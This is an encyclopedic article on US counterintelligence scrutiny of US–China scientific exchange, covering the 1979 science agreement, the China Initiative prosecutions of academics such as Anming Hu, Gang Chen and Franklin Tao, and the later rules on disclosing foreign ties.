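# Counterintelligence scrutiny of US–China scientific exchange, from the China Initiative to AI

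## How US–China scientific exchange works and why it is watched

US–China scientific exchange is the movement of students, researchers, papers, data and research money between the two countries. It has had an official basis since 1979, and by the 2010s the two countries wrote more scientific papers together than any other pair. Since 2018 the US government has also treated the exchange as a possible route for espionage and the loss of technology. This made ordinary academic contact subject to counterintelligence, the government's work to detect and stop foreign spying, including the covert collection of technology. The government has acted through prosecutions, grant conditions, visas and export controls, and in 2026 it applied export controls to artificial intelligence (AI) models themselves.

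### The forms of exchange

Students make up the largest flow. The Institute of International Education (IIE), which runs the yearly census of foreign students in the United States, counted 254,458 from China in 2025/26. They included 114,043 graduate students, 74,594 undergraduates and 61,545 people who had finished their courses and were working in the country on a student visa, according to IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026). The total peaked at about 372,500 in 2019/20, according to a digest of the same census by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026). Mathematics and computer science now take 23.3% of the Chinese students and engineering 18%, so a large share of them study the fields that worry security officials most. Far fewer students go the other way. About 2,700 Americans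 studied in China in 2024/25, up by more than half from the year before.

Postdoctoral researchers, who hold a doctorate and work in an established scientist's laboratory on a short contract, are not included in the student count. Their work shows up in joint papers, which have at least one author in each country. There were about 45,000 of these in 2022, down from some 55,000 in 2017, according to US National Science Foundation figures in the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. The institute is a Washington think tank that argues for continued engagement. These figures count a paper based on years of shared laboratory work the same as one from a project that a former student finished with an old supervisor by email.

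Joint appointments are harder to count. They give one researcher posts in both countries, often with a second laboratory and source of funding. Some universities also built joint institutes, such as the one the University of Michigan ran with Shanghai Jiao Tong University until political criticism forced it to cut back.

Companies also take part in the exchange. Microsoft opened the laboratory now called Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in 1998. The lab gave Microsoft access to Chinese talent and trained Chinese researchers in industrial computer science, and several of them later used that training to lead AI work at Chinese companies. Exchange also happens at scientific conferences and in track-two dialogues, in which experts from rival countries talk without officially representing their governments.

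### The Science and Technology Agreement

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries opened diplomatic relations. The United States signed largely for strategic reasons, since closer ties with China helped to counter the Soviet Union. The agreement sets common terms on matters such as intellectual property and the release of results, but doesn't oblige either side to run any particular project. It covers about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress.

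The US–China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement has a mixed record, which both its supporters and its critics can cite. Cooperation under it included a decades-long study that helped to prevent millions of birth defects and influenza surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine, according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Congressional Research Service notes that China reportedly withheld flu strains that US vaccine makers needed, and that in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan.

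The two governments extended the agreement six months at a time from August 2023, let it lapse on 27 August 2024, and signed a renewal on 13 December. The renewal lasts five years and is backdated to the day of the lapse, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

The renewed text is much narrower. Earlier versions also encouraged cooperation among universities and students, in the social sciences and humanities as well as the natural sciences. According to CSIS, the 2024 version covers only work between the two governments and only the hard sciences. It also bars each side from arbitrarily detaining or intimidating visiting scientists or stopping them from leaving the country, and an annex deals with access to data. According to the Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*,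 the State Department said the agreement covers only basic research and does not help develop "critical and emerging technologies", a category that includes AI and quantum computing. China IPR (2025), a specialist blog on Chinese intellectual property, adds that US agencies must now clear technological projects among themselves first, and calls the result a "narrow and weak bridge".

None of this forbids US professors to write papers with colleagues in China. University scientists do most of the joint work and never needed the agreement to do it, but they can no longer point to it when someone asks whether their government approves.

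### Spying, theft, non-disclosure and lawful transfer

Public argument about Chinese "espionage" in science often runs together four different things. They break different laws, or none.

Spying is covert work for a foreign government, and it can be a crime even when the information is not secret. Ji Chaoqun, an engineering student in Chicago, bought background reports on eight people from commercial websites and passed them to an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, which was looking for recruits. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an agent of China without notifying the US government.

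A trade secret is information that a company protects and that has value because rivals lack it. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, took formulas for the coatings inside drinks cans and planned to produce them with a Chinese company. Stealing a trade secret becomes economic espionage under US law when the thief means to benefit a foreign government or its agent. In 2021 a jury convicted her of both trade secret theft and economic espionage.

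Scientists with undisclosed foreign ties do wrong by hiding a post or grant abroad from a university or funding agency that asked about it. The post or grant itself may be legal, and the research may be open. In December 2021, a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to federal officials about paid work for a university in Wuhan, and of tax offences. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets.

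Universities and journals exist to share knowledge lawfully. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published the residual network, a way of building neural networks with many more layers than had been practical before. Laboratories in the United States and China began using it at once, without needing a licence or espionage.

The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2017 US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the 1979 agreement, and that China had commercialised them without commercial benefit to the United States. That is a real grievance about who profited from joint work, but the number of patents alone does not show theft. Part of the problem was legal. The agreement promised a fair division of inventions, but until their revision in 2019, Chinese import regulations gave the Chinese side any improvement made in China,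 on China IPR's reading. Better drafting might have fixed that conflict, though better counterintelligence would not have.

### The case for concern

US officials' concern starts with the Chinese state's reach into research. Beijing's policy of military–civil fusion aims to move technology between civilian and military users, and the Pentagon regards China's civilian research system as part of it. On that view, a joint paper on materials or robotics may strengthen the Chinese armed forces, whatever its authors intended. *CCP on the Quad*, a 2024 report by a committee of the House of Representatives, went further and described academic cooperation as cover for a system that moves critical technology to blacklisted Chinese organisations. The worry extends beyond opponents of exchange. On the day of the 2024 renewal, a State Department official said that the United States still had "significant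 concerns" about China's science strategy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in February 2018 that China used "nontraditional collectors", including professors, scientists and students, and that nearly every FBI field office was seeing this. The term refers to people with real careers who gather information on the side, whether for money, out of patriotism or under pressure. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 gives the claim some legal basis, because it requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work.

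Cases like Ji's show that the method exists but not how common it is, which is the more important question when a quarter of a million Chinese students are in the country. The duty also cannot help an investigator tell one student from another, because it falls on every Chinese citizen. If officials treat the duty itself as the warning sign, they are judging students by nationality.

Talent recruitment programmes raise a more concrete problem. These state-backed schemes offer posts, money or laboratories to researchers abroad, and joining one is not in itself a crime in the United States. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 to bring back scientists who had emigrated, but it also took foreigners. Many participants moved to China full time. Others kept their American jobs and spent part of the year at a Chinese university, and these part-time arrangements drew most of the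 suspicion. A Senate subcommittee that examined contracts in 2019 found terms that could require a participant to keep the arrangement confidential or hand over rights in new inventions. Someone who has signed such a contract owes conflicting duties to two employers, and the American one may not know. The can-coating scheme included a bid for Thousand Talents money. But many countries pay to bring their scientists home, and an investigator can infer little from a generous salary in Shanghai without reading the contract.

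Officials also object that the exchange is lopsided. The Congressional Research Service compared about 124,000 Chinese graduate students in the United States in 2023 with a reported 469 American students in China. China also organises its side of the exchange in a way that Washington does not. China's most recent detailed accounting lists 141 science diplomats in 69 offices abroad, who track foreign technology policy, look for research partners and maintain ties with Chinese scientists overseas, according to the Quincy Institute's *China’s Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation*. All of this is open and legal, which is partly why critics think criminal enforcement cannot be enough.

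### The case for openness

The older argument for exchange was that American science depends on foreign talent, which is still true. The newer argument is that American scientists can now learn a great deal from China. Agarwal, in *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing*, cites the National Science Board's 2026 indicators to report that China spent $1.028 trillion on research and development in 2024, adjusted for international comparison, and passed the United States as the largest performer of research. Chinese authors produced over 35% of papers in top-tier journals in 2022 and American authors about 25%, according to a working paper by the economists Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao, cited by ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank. In 1980 the American share was 60% and the Chinese share was close to zero.

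Advocates of exchange say that if leading research is being done in China, an American laboratory that cuts its Chinese ties will lose track of it, and the US government will lose a cheap way to learn what Chinese laboratories can do. Clarivate, a company that indexes scientific papers, finds that continued joint work with China has helped sustain US research output in engineering and the health sciences.

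The Quincy Institute adds that Chinese science kept rising while joint work with Americans fell, and infers that much of the rise comes from within China. That inference is fair, but it leaves open how fast Chinese science would have grown with more contact, and how much it owes to the decades before 2018, when contact was easy. A stronger China has more to offer as a partner, but it can also make faster use of what it learns. Sceptics quoted by the Congressional Research Service expect China to shut Americans out of key fields as it catches up, as it has in other sectors.

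The dispute is mostly about which research to restrict. Few supporters of open exchange want joint work on hypersonic missiles, and the 2024 renewal of the US–China science and technology agreement shows that a wary government still saw some value in shared earthquake and disease research. AI is much harder to classify, because hospitals, weapons laboratories and chatbot companies use the same methods.

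### AI safety and AI capability

AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems behave as intended, measure their dangers, or check claims about them. A safety team might test whether a model will help a user make a pathogen, or search its internal workings for signs of deception. Capability research tries to make systems able to do more, such as write longer programs, prove harder theorems, or work for days without help. The two differ in purpose more than in technique. They use the same chips and often the same training methods, and a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful. When safety work also makes a model more capable, researchers call the gain a capability externality. Such gains are the main reason officials hesitate to exempt safety work from rules written to slow a rival.

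### Timeline of the main measures, 2018–2026

- August 2018: The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, warns universities about undisclosed foreign ties.
- November 2018: The Justice Department launches the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and related offences linked to China.
- May 2020: Presidential Proclamation 10043 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to military–civil fusion.
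- January 2021: A presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, tells funding agencies to standardise what researchers must disclose.
- February 2022: The Justice Department ends the China Initiative.
- August 2022: The CHIPS and Science Act tells agencies to keep members of "malign" talent programmes off federally funded projects.
- October 2022: The Commerce Department restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment.
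- December 2024: The two governments renew the Science and Technology Agreement in narrower form.
- May 2025: The State Department threatens to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas.
- May 2026: Members of Congress introduce the SIRA Act, which would ban federally funded work with blacklisted Chinese entities, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026).
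- May 2026: The White House budget office proposes a grants rule that would extend NASA's bar on bilateral work with China to every federal agency, by the account in Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026).
- June 2026: A US directive applies export controls to AI models.
- By August 2026: The Pentagon adds some of China's most prominent universities to its research-security blacklist, according to China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026).
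- September 2026: Congress blocks the grants rule until 11 December, as AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* explains.
- September 2026: The two presidents agree on an official AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

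## The China Initiative: from suspicion to prosecution, 2018–2022

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. It made trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage linked to China a priority for federal prosecutors, and set up a steering group of senior officials and US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts, to move such cases along. It created no new crimes or investigative powers. One stated goal was to develop a strategy for dealing with "non-traditional collectors" in laboratories and universities, a concept Christopher Wray had presented to the Senate nine months earlier.

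On the same day, Sessions unveiled charges against Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker accused of conspiring to steal memory-chip designs from the American company Micron. Most people would expect a programme against economic espionage to bring cases like this, but it became notorious for prosecuting professors over their paperwork.

### How investigators built a case

A case against an academic often began with a lead that had little to do with the eventual charge. In January 2020, border officers at Boston's airport stopped Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) returning from China, and took his laptop and phone. Funding agencies supplied other leads by comparing researchers' grant forms with the Chinese affiliations on their papers. The FBI also asked the agencies for help. The inspector general of the National Science Foundation (NSF) told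 Congress in 2021 that the FBI's inquiries alone could occupy one of her staff full time, according to Thomas (2022) in the American Institute of Physics article *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter*.

A visiting scholar at the University of Kansas, angry over an authorship dispute, threatened to report the chemist Feng "Franklin" Tao to the FBI as a "tech spy" unless he paid her $300,000. When Tao ignored her, she sent the bureau an anonymous tip and impersonated other people to make further accusations, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (10th Cir. 2024). The FBI opened an espionage investigation based on these accusations but found no espionage.

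Agents usually interviewed the researcher next, asking about ties to China, and a knowingly false answer on a material point could itself be a crime. In April 2018 the FBI agent Kujtim Sadiku interviewed Anming Hu, a nanotechnology specialist at the University of Tennessee, because he had information that Hu belonged to the Thousand Talents Plan. Hu denied it and Sadiku believed him, according to the trial judge's account in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee's *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (2021). But Hu had also mentioned grants from NASA. Sadiku knew nothing about NASA grants, so he read up on them, and the investigation continued for well over a year with the grants as its new subject. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reported that the FBI admitted at trial that it had put Hu under surveillance for two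 years after he refused its request to spy for the United States.

Agents then collected emails, employment contracts and university disclosure forms, and prosecutors looked for a charge to fit them. An indictment had immediate effects. Tao's university put him on leave and his funders suspended his grants, years before any court had settled whether he had committed a crime. The next stage was a plea bargain or a trial. Even a guilty verdict could be overturned, because a federal judge must acquit if no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence. Judges' acquittals decided two of the best-known cases.

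### What prosecutors had to prove

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 contains two offences, economic espionage and ordinary trade-secret theft, but prosecutors mostly charged academics under two much older and broader laws, against wire fraud and false statements.

| Offence | What the government must prove | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | The information was a trade secret. The defendant knowingly took, copied or received it without permission, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent. | 15 years |
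| Trade-secret theft | The information was a trade secret connected with a product or service in commerce. The defendant knowingly took it to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer. | 10 years |
| Wire fraud | The defendant had a scheme to deceive a victim, intended to deprive the victim of money or property, and used an interstate electronic message to carry it out. | 20 years |
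| False statement | The defendant made an untrue statement on a matter within a federal agency's authority, knew that it was untrue, acted wilfully, and the statement was material. | 5 years |

"Material" means capable of influencing a decision. The Ninth Circuit's *24.10 False Statement to Government Agency (18 U.S.C. § 1001)*, a model instruction for juries in western states, treats a defendant as acting wilfully only if they knew their conduct was unlawful, so an honest mistake on a confusing form is not a crime.

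Both offences under the 1996 act require a trade secret, and most university science does not involve one. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, but a professor's job is to publish it. The law review article *Academic Economic Espionage?* (Rowe, 2023) argues that universities have no formal exemption from espionage law but may have one in practice, because they lack the proprietary culture central to espionage cases. Prosecutors who suspected a chemist of taking know-how to China would have had to identify a trade secret and its owner, when often neither existed.

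Prosecutors could bring a disclosure case with just a contract from China and a form that omitted it. Wire fraud also required an electronic communication, which was easy to find because universities send grant paperwork by email. One of the wire-fraud counts against Hu rested on an invoice for $5,000. Proving these cases was harder, because prosecutors had to show that the researcher meant to cheat a funder or that the omission could have affected the funder's actions.

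### Anming Hu

Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from funding bilateral work with China or any "Chinese-owned company". Hu had a part-time contract with the Beijing University of Technology that paid about $4,700 a month for at least two months' work a year. Every year he answered "no" to the question about outside employment on the University of Tennessee's forms. Prosecutors said he had hidden the Beijing job so that his university would wrongly certify that it was obeying the NASA rule. In February 2020 they charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements. The statements were certifications on the university's invoices, which its accounting staff had signed in good faith.

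The government's witnesses did little to help its case. NASA's investigator testified that the agency was satisfied with the research and that Hu "did not steal money from NASA". Neither the investigator nor Sadiku had read all of the annual reports in which Hu listed his publications, some of which named both of his universities. A Tennessee official had written to Hu that the university understood the NASA rule not to apply to faculty, staff and students. Hu had offered letters from Chinese collaborators for one NASA proposal, but his American colleagues had removed them. One of the two NASA agreements in the case went ahead after the university knew of the investigation. The official who signed it had first asked federal agents for advice through the university's lawyers and was told to proceed.

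The jury deadlocked in June 2021. Prosecutors announced that they would retry Hu, but Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him on every count that September. Varlan held that even if Hu had deceived NASA, he had not defrauded it. In an example Varlan borrowed from another court, a man falsely tells his neighbour that his child is ill so that she will hurry over and change a dollar into quarters. He has not defrauded her, because she receives a dollar for her four quarters. NASA had likewise received the research it paid for. Varlan also found no adequate evidence that Hu knew the NASA rule covered his job. The contracts named China and Chinese-owned companies, and no one could show that Hu had received NASA's guidance that these terms included Chinese universities.

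The argument about the quarters would probably fail today. In May 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* that wire fraud doesn't require economic loss. A painting contractor had won public jobs in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The state was content with the painting, but the court upheld his conviction because he had lied to obtain the state's money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains. Hu's case was similar in that his work was sound and his alleged lie concerned a condition attached to public money. But prosecutors would still lack proof that Hu understood the condition. If an agency now asks a clear question and a researcher lies in reply, a fraud charge is easier to sustain than it was in 2021.

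### Gang Chen

Agents arrested Chen on 14 January 2021. The indictment charged him with two counts of wire fraud, one of failing to report a foreign bank account and one of making a false statement in a tax return. In *MIT Professor Indicted on Charges Relating to Grant Fraud*, the Department of Justice alleged that he had advised Chinese officials, belonged to at least two talent programmes, and received about $29 million in foreign funding since 2013, including $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT's president replied that the Shenzhen money was part of an agreement with MIT itself, for research and teaching by a group of its staff. The fraud charges concerned only what Chen had left off a 2017 application to the Energy Department.

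The government dropped the case against Chen a year later. According to Thomas, prosecutors had reportedly learned from the Energy Department that it had not required Chen to disclose the activities, and that knowing about them would not have changed its decision to fund him. The Associated Press (2022) reported that Rachael Rollins, the US attorney in Boston, said her office could no longer meet its burden of proof because of new information.

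It is hard to see why this took a year. The Energy Department was the supposed victim, and its inspector general's office took part in the investigation. The obvious question before any arrest was whether the department cared about the omission. Chen later said that prosecutors had offered him a deal without a guilty plea and he had refused it because it might not clear his name. By then his research group had broken up.

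### Franklin Tao

Tao's conduct was harder to defend than Chen's. In 2017 he applied to the Changjiang Scholars programme, a Chinese talent scheme, with Fuzhou University as his sponsor. Fuzhou offered him a full-time post with a salary of about $85,000 and some $4.5 million for research and equipment, according to the Kansas federal trial judge's 2022 ruling in *United States of America v. Feng Tao*. Tao asked one colleague how he might split his time with a university in Germany, and told another that saying nothing would be "problematic if this thing were ever looked into". In September 2018 he left the disclosure section of his annual conflict-of-interest form blank, and from December he spent most of eight months in China. Prosecutors never produced a signed contract or evidence that Fuzhou had paid him.

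Prosecutors charged Tao with ten counts and eventually lost all of them. They dropped two before trial. In April 2022 the jury acquitted him on four and convicted him on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge, Julie Robinson, then threw out the fraud convictions. She found that Tao had been deceptive but had not obtained money or property through the deception, because he had earned his University of Kansas salary and done the research that his funders paid for. Robinson sentenced him on the false-statement count to time served and two years of supervised release.

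The Tenth Circuit overturned that last conviction by two votes to one on 11 July 2024. The majority assumed that the form was false and asked only whether the falsehood was material, meaning that it could have influenced a decision by Tao's funders, the Energy Department and the NSF. Kansas had submitted its last funding proposals for Tao in October and December 2017. The NSF made its award in June 2018 and the Energy Department on 18 September. Tao signed the form a week later. Neither agency had a proposal of his to consider then or later, so there was no funding decision for the form to influence.

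As a fallback, prosecutors argued that the blank form stopped Kansas from managing conflicts of interest on the NSF's behalf. The majority replied that the NSF's conflict policy covered only certain financial interests above $10,000, that nobody had shown Tao had one, and that the Energy Department had no such policy. The majority also rejected the argument that the agencies must have cared because they suspended his grants. The agencies suspended them after the indictment, and the majority wrote that the government "may not manufacture materiality by charging someone with a federal crime".

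Judge Mary Beck Briscoe dissented. She reasoned that agencies plainly want to know whether a scientist they are paying has promised his time to someone else, and that earlier rulings allow a statement to be material even when the official has already decided. This is a persuasive description of what funders care about. The majority answered that a crime requires an actual decision that the lie could have affected, citing similar rulings from other appeals courts. Under its approach, the same blank form might have been a crime if Tao had signed it a year earlier, with a Fuzhou post to hide and Kansas about to apply for his grants.

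### Charles Lieber

Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, is the only one of these four defendants whose convictions stand and the only one not of Chinese descent. He had signed a Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology that promised up to $50,000 a month. When Defense Department investigators asked him about the programme in 2018, he denied having been invited to join it, and he later led Harvard to give the National Institutes of Health (NIH) a false account of his ties to Wuhan. He also left Chinese income off his tax returns and did not report a Chinese bank account.

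In December 2021 a jury took less than three hours to convict Lieber on all six counts. Prosecutors in this case did not need to argue about what a grants office might have done with a form, because Lieber had given false answers to investigators' direct questions. The tax counts did not depend on funders. Even so, Thomas points out, the trial portrayed a man who had treated his work in China, and the people asking about it, carelessly enough to put himself in legal danger, rather than one who had exploited American institutions by stealth. In April 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution. Two years later he took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

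The case against Simon Ang, an electrical engineer at the University of Arkansas, was similar but smaller. The government charged him with 59 counts and dropped 58 of them in January 2022 when he agreed to plead guilty to one false statement to the FBI, according to Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022). He had lied about being named as an inventor on Chinese patents. The fraud charges, which were the reason for the prosecution, never reached a jury. In both cases, a conviction that stood was for lying to investigators after they had begun asking questions.

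### The counts

The Justice Department never defined what made a case part of the China Initiative, so totals vary by list. The fullest list is a database that Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao published in MIT Technology Review in December 2021. They started with the department's own web page, added cases that officials had linked to the programme elsewhere, and followed them through court records. They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nineteen of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, and 88% of the individuals charged were of Chinese heritage. Two days after the reporters asked the department for comment, it revised its web page and removed 39 defendants.

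The conviction figure makes the government's record look worse than it should, and it doesn't show that the other three-quarters of defendants were innocent. Some were hackers or officials in China who will never appear in an American court, and many other cases were still open at the end of 2021.

The academic and corporate cases had quite different results. Disclosure cases against academics made up a little under a third of the database. By late January 2022 the government had dropped its charges against Chen; Qing Wang, a Cleveland Clinic researcher whose lawyer said he had disclosed the affiliation at issue; and five Chinese nationals accused of hiding military ties on visa applications. Hu had been acquitted. By Thomas's count, Lieber was the only academic convicted at trial, though others had pleaded guilty. The government's strongest result among these was probably the case of Song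 Guo Zheng, an Ohio State University immunologist who hid Chinese funding while using about $4 million in NIH grants. He received 37 months in prison.

In corporate cases, prosecutors could usually identify a trade secret and its owner, as they did in the case of Xiaorong You, which involved can coatings. Xiang Haitao, a former Monsanto scientist, pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit economic espionage involving farming software. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer who had handled the Chicago student Ji Chaoqun, of plotting to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Xu had lured a GE engineer to China with an invitation to lecture at a university in Nanjing, a method that should worry defenders of open exchange.

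Corporate cases could fail too. In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, the company in the indictment that Sessions announced on the programme's first day. Its Taiwanese partner, United Microelectronics, had already pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft and paid $60 million.

### Why the department ended the programme

Matthew Olsen began a review of the initiative soon after taking over the Justice Department's National Security Division in late 2021. He announced its end on 23 February 2022 in a speech at George Mason University, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), and gave several reasons. Civil rights groups had told him that the programme fed suspicion of people of Chinese descent at a time of rising anti-Asian violence, and scientists had told him that grant-fraud prosecutions were frightening researchers. He also thought that a programme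 named after one country no longer suited a department that also faced threats from Russia, Iran and North Korea.

He said that China "stands apart" from other hostile states and promised to keep prosecuting its agents. But he conceded that grouping cases under the label had encouraged a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct connected with China. David Laufman, who had run the division's counterintelligence section, agreed that retiring the name was overdue and that the department could do the work without "an inflammatory moniker", according to WFDD (2022), a public radio station.

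For scientists, the important change was that Olsen's division would now take an active part in every academic case. It would weigh the evidence of intent and materiality and the connection to national security, and consider whether a civil or administrative penalty would be enough. Researchers who voluntarily corrected old disclosures could expect that to count against prosecution. These tests were sensible, and the cases against Hu and Chen had just failed on intent and materiality. But Olsen did not apply them to cases already under way, saying that the department was comfortable with those cases and stood behind them. Tao's trial opened less than four weeks later, and more than two years after that the Tenth Circuit threw out what was left of the case for lack of materiality.

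Prosecutors continued to bring theft cases after the Justice Department dropped the China Initiative name, including one against the Google engineer Linwei Ding. Universities and funding agencies took over most cases of suspected undisclosed ties, and such investigations have multiplied again since 2025.

### Real threat or racial profiling?

The best argument for the programme is that the theft was real. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists 152 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage. Where CSIS could identify the purpose, 48% sought commercial technology and 38% military technology. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) argues that economic espionage was a significant part of the Thousand Talents Plan and that it affected private companies as well as universities. The convictions of Xu and You support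 part of this, but they do much less to justify the academic prosecutions, which rarely alleged theft. The department's supporters are largely right about the corporate cases they tend to cite, as are its critics about the academic ones.

Supporters also say that the programme deterred people, and it probably did. After 2018, researchers knew that hiding a contract in Wuhan was a serious matter. Tao sent his wife news articles about other professors' prosecutions, but he went ahead anyway. There is no way to count the thefts that the programme prevented, however, and fear of prosecution also discouraged lawful work and led some scientists to leave the country.

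The claim that nobody ever found the programme to be biased gets little support from Olsen's review. Olsen said he believed that genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions. But his review was internal, and he described its key question as whether the framework still served the department's strategic needs. It was not a study of whether prosecutors had treated similar people differently.

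Critics rely heavily on the 88% figure, but on its own it proves less than they suggest. Because the Thousand Talents Plan mainly sought Chinese emigrants, most people with such contracts are ethnically Chinese, and even a perfectly fair search for hidden contracts would turn up mostly ethnically Chinese defendants. The CSIS survey offers only a rough comparison for judging whether the initiative looked too narrowly. In the survey, 33% of cases with a known actor involved people who were not Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, because the survey includes hacking by officers in China and leaves out smuggling, and its categories seem to follow citizenship and employment rather than ancestry.

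Case outcomes are a better test, because if prosecutors accept weaker evidence against one group, more of the cases against that group should fail. Andrew Kim, a lawyer and visiting scholar at South Texas College of Law Houston, examined economic espionage cases from 1996 to 2020 for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. His findings fit this prediction. MIT Technology Review reported that prosecutors brought Economic Espionage Act charges disproportionately against people of Chinese heritage, but won convictions against them at a clearly lower rate than against other defendants.

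Another explanation, an innocent one, is that cases linked to China may be harder to win because witnesses and documents are abroad and some defendants never return. Kim's data also come mostly from before the initiative and omit the fraud and false-statement charges the initiative relied on against academics. Still, Chen's case looks very much like the result of a lower standard, because prosecutors indicted him without establishing that the Energy Department had wanted the information. So does Hu's, where the investigation continued after the original suspicion collapsed in the first interview.

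It seems fair to separate the programme's design from the motives of the people who ran it. The disclosure forms applied to posts in every country, and Tao would also have broken his university's rules if his undisclosed job had been the German one he pretended to be considering. But the initiative directed investigators to look for ties to China alone. Given who has such ties, that choice made it nearly certain that bad leads and weak cases would mostly harm ethnically Chinese scientists, whether or not any agent or prosecutor was prejudiced. Prejudice in individual decisions is much harder to establish. The department has not published how many people it investigated and then decided not to charge, or their backgrounds, and without that information outsiders cannot tell whether the same evidence led to different decisions.

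## Disclosure rules, funding bars and investigations without charges

Funding agencies can refuse or suspend a researcher's grant over undisclosed ties to China, and universities can dismiss the researcher, without a prosecutor bringing charges or a court reviewing the evidence. These penalties are part of what officials call research security, the rules and checks meant to keep foreign governments from misusing publicly funded research. Research security measures have affected far more academics than the China Initiative did. For years they mainly required researchers to disclose foreign ties, but in 2026 agencies and members of Congress have been moving towards banning many ties to China.

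### What an applicant must disclose

The basic rules come from NSPM-33, the presidential memorandum of January 2021. The leading scientists on a federal grant application must list their jobs and appointments in every country, paid or unpaid. They must also list other support for their research and any foreign talent recruitment programme they have joined or applied to. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) summarises the aim as revealing conflicts of interest and conflicts of commitment. Researchers have a conflict of interest when outside money could bias their work, and a conflict of commitment when they have promised the same working hours to two employers.

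NSPM-33 requires agencies to ask whether a researcher holds a post in China, but it does not forbid such posts. The Energy Department reportedly had not asked about them in Gang Chen's case.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is stricter about "malign" talent programmes and bars their members from federally funded projects. The sponsor of a malign programme is typically the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an institution based there. The contract must also offer money or another benefit in return for conduct specified in the act, such as handing over intellectual property without permission, recruiting colleagues, or hiding the arrangement from an American employer. Publishing with Chinese colleagues or speaking at a conference in Beijing does not normally count.

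Applicants certify that they belong to no such programme. In autumn 2025 NSF began requiring the lead scientist to certify this personally, and soon afterwards it added a requirement for research-security training, according to notices from the University of California, San Francisco. The definition is sensible because it depends on what someone has agreed to do rather than on their nationality, but applying it requires scientists to read contracts as a lawyer would.

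### How a mismatch becomes a dismissal

The best-documented inquiries are NIH's, which began in 2018 under the agency's older disclosure rules. In *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*, Lauer and Valdez (2022) reported that cases most commonly began when staff compared a scientist's papers with the grant forms and found a Chinese post or grant that appeared only in the papers. Michael Lauer ran the inquiries as NIH's deputy director for research grants.

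The FBI played a larger role at the start. As of June 2020, NIH had identified 399 scientists "of possible concern", of whom the FBI had flagged 121 and their own universities 44, according to Science's *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe*. By 2022, referrals from the FBI and the Justice Department had fallen, and more universities or researchers were reporting problems themselves. Starting an inquiry by comparing documents is fairer than starting from a tip like the one against Franklin Tao, because the scientist chose to publish the evidence. The comparison can still mislead, because an affiliation on a paper may be honorary, with no salary or duties.

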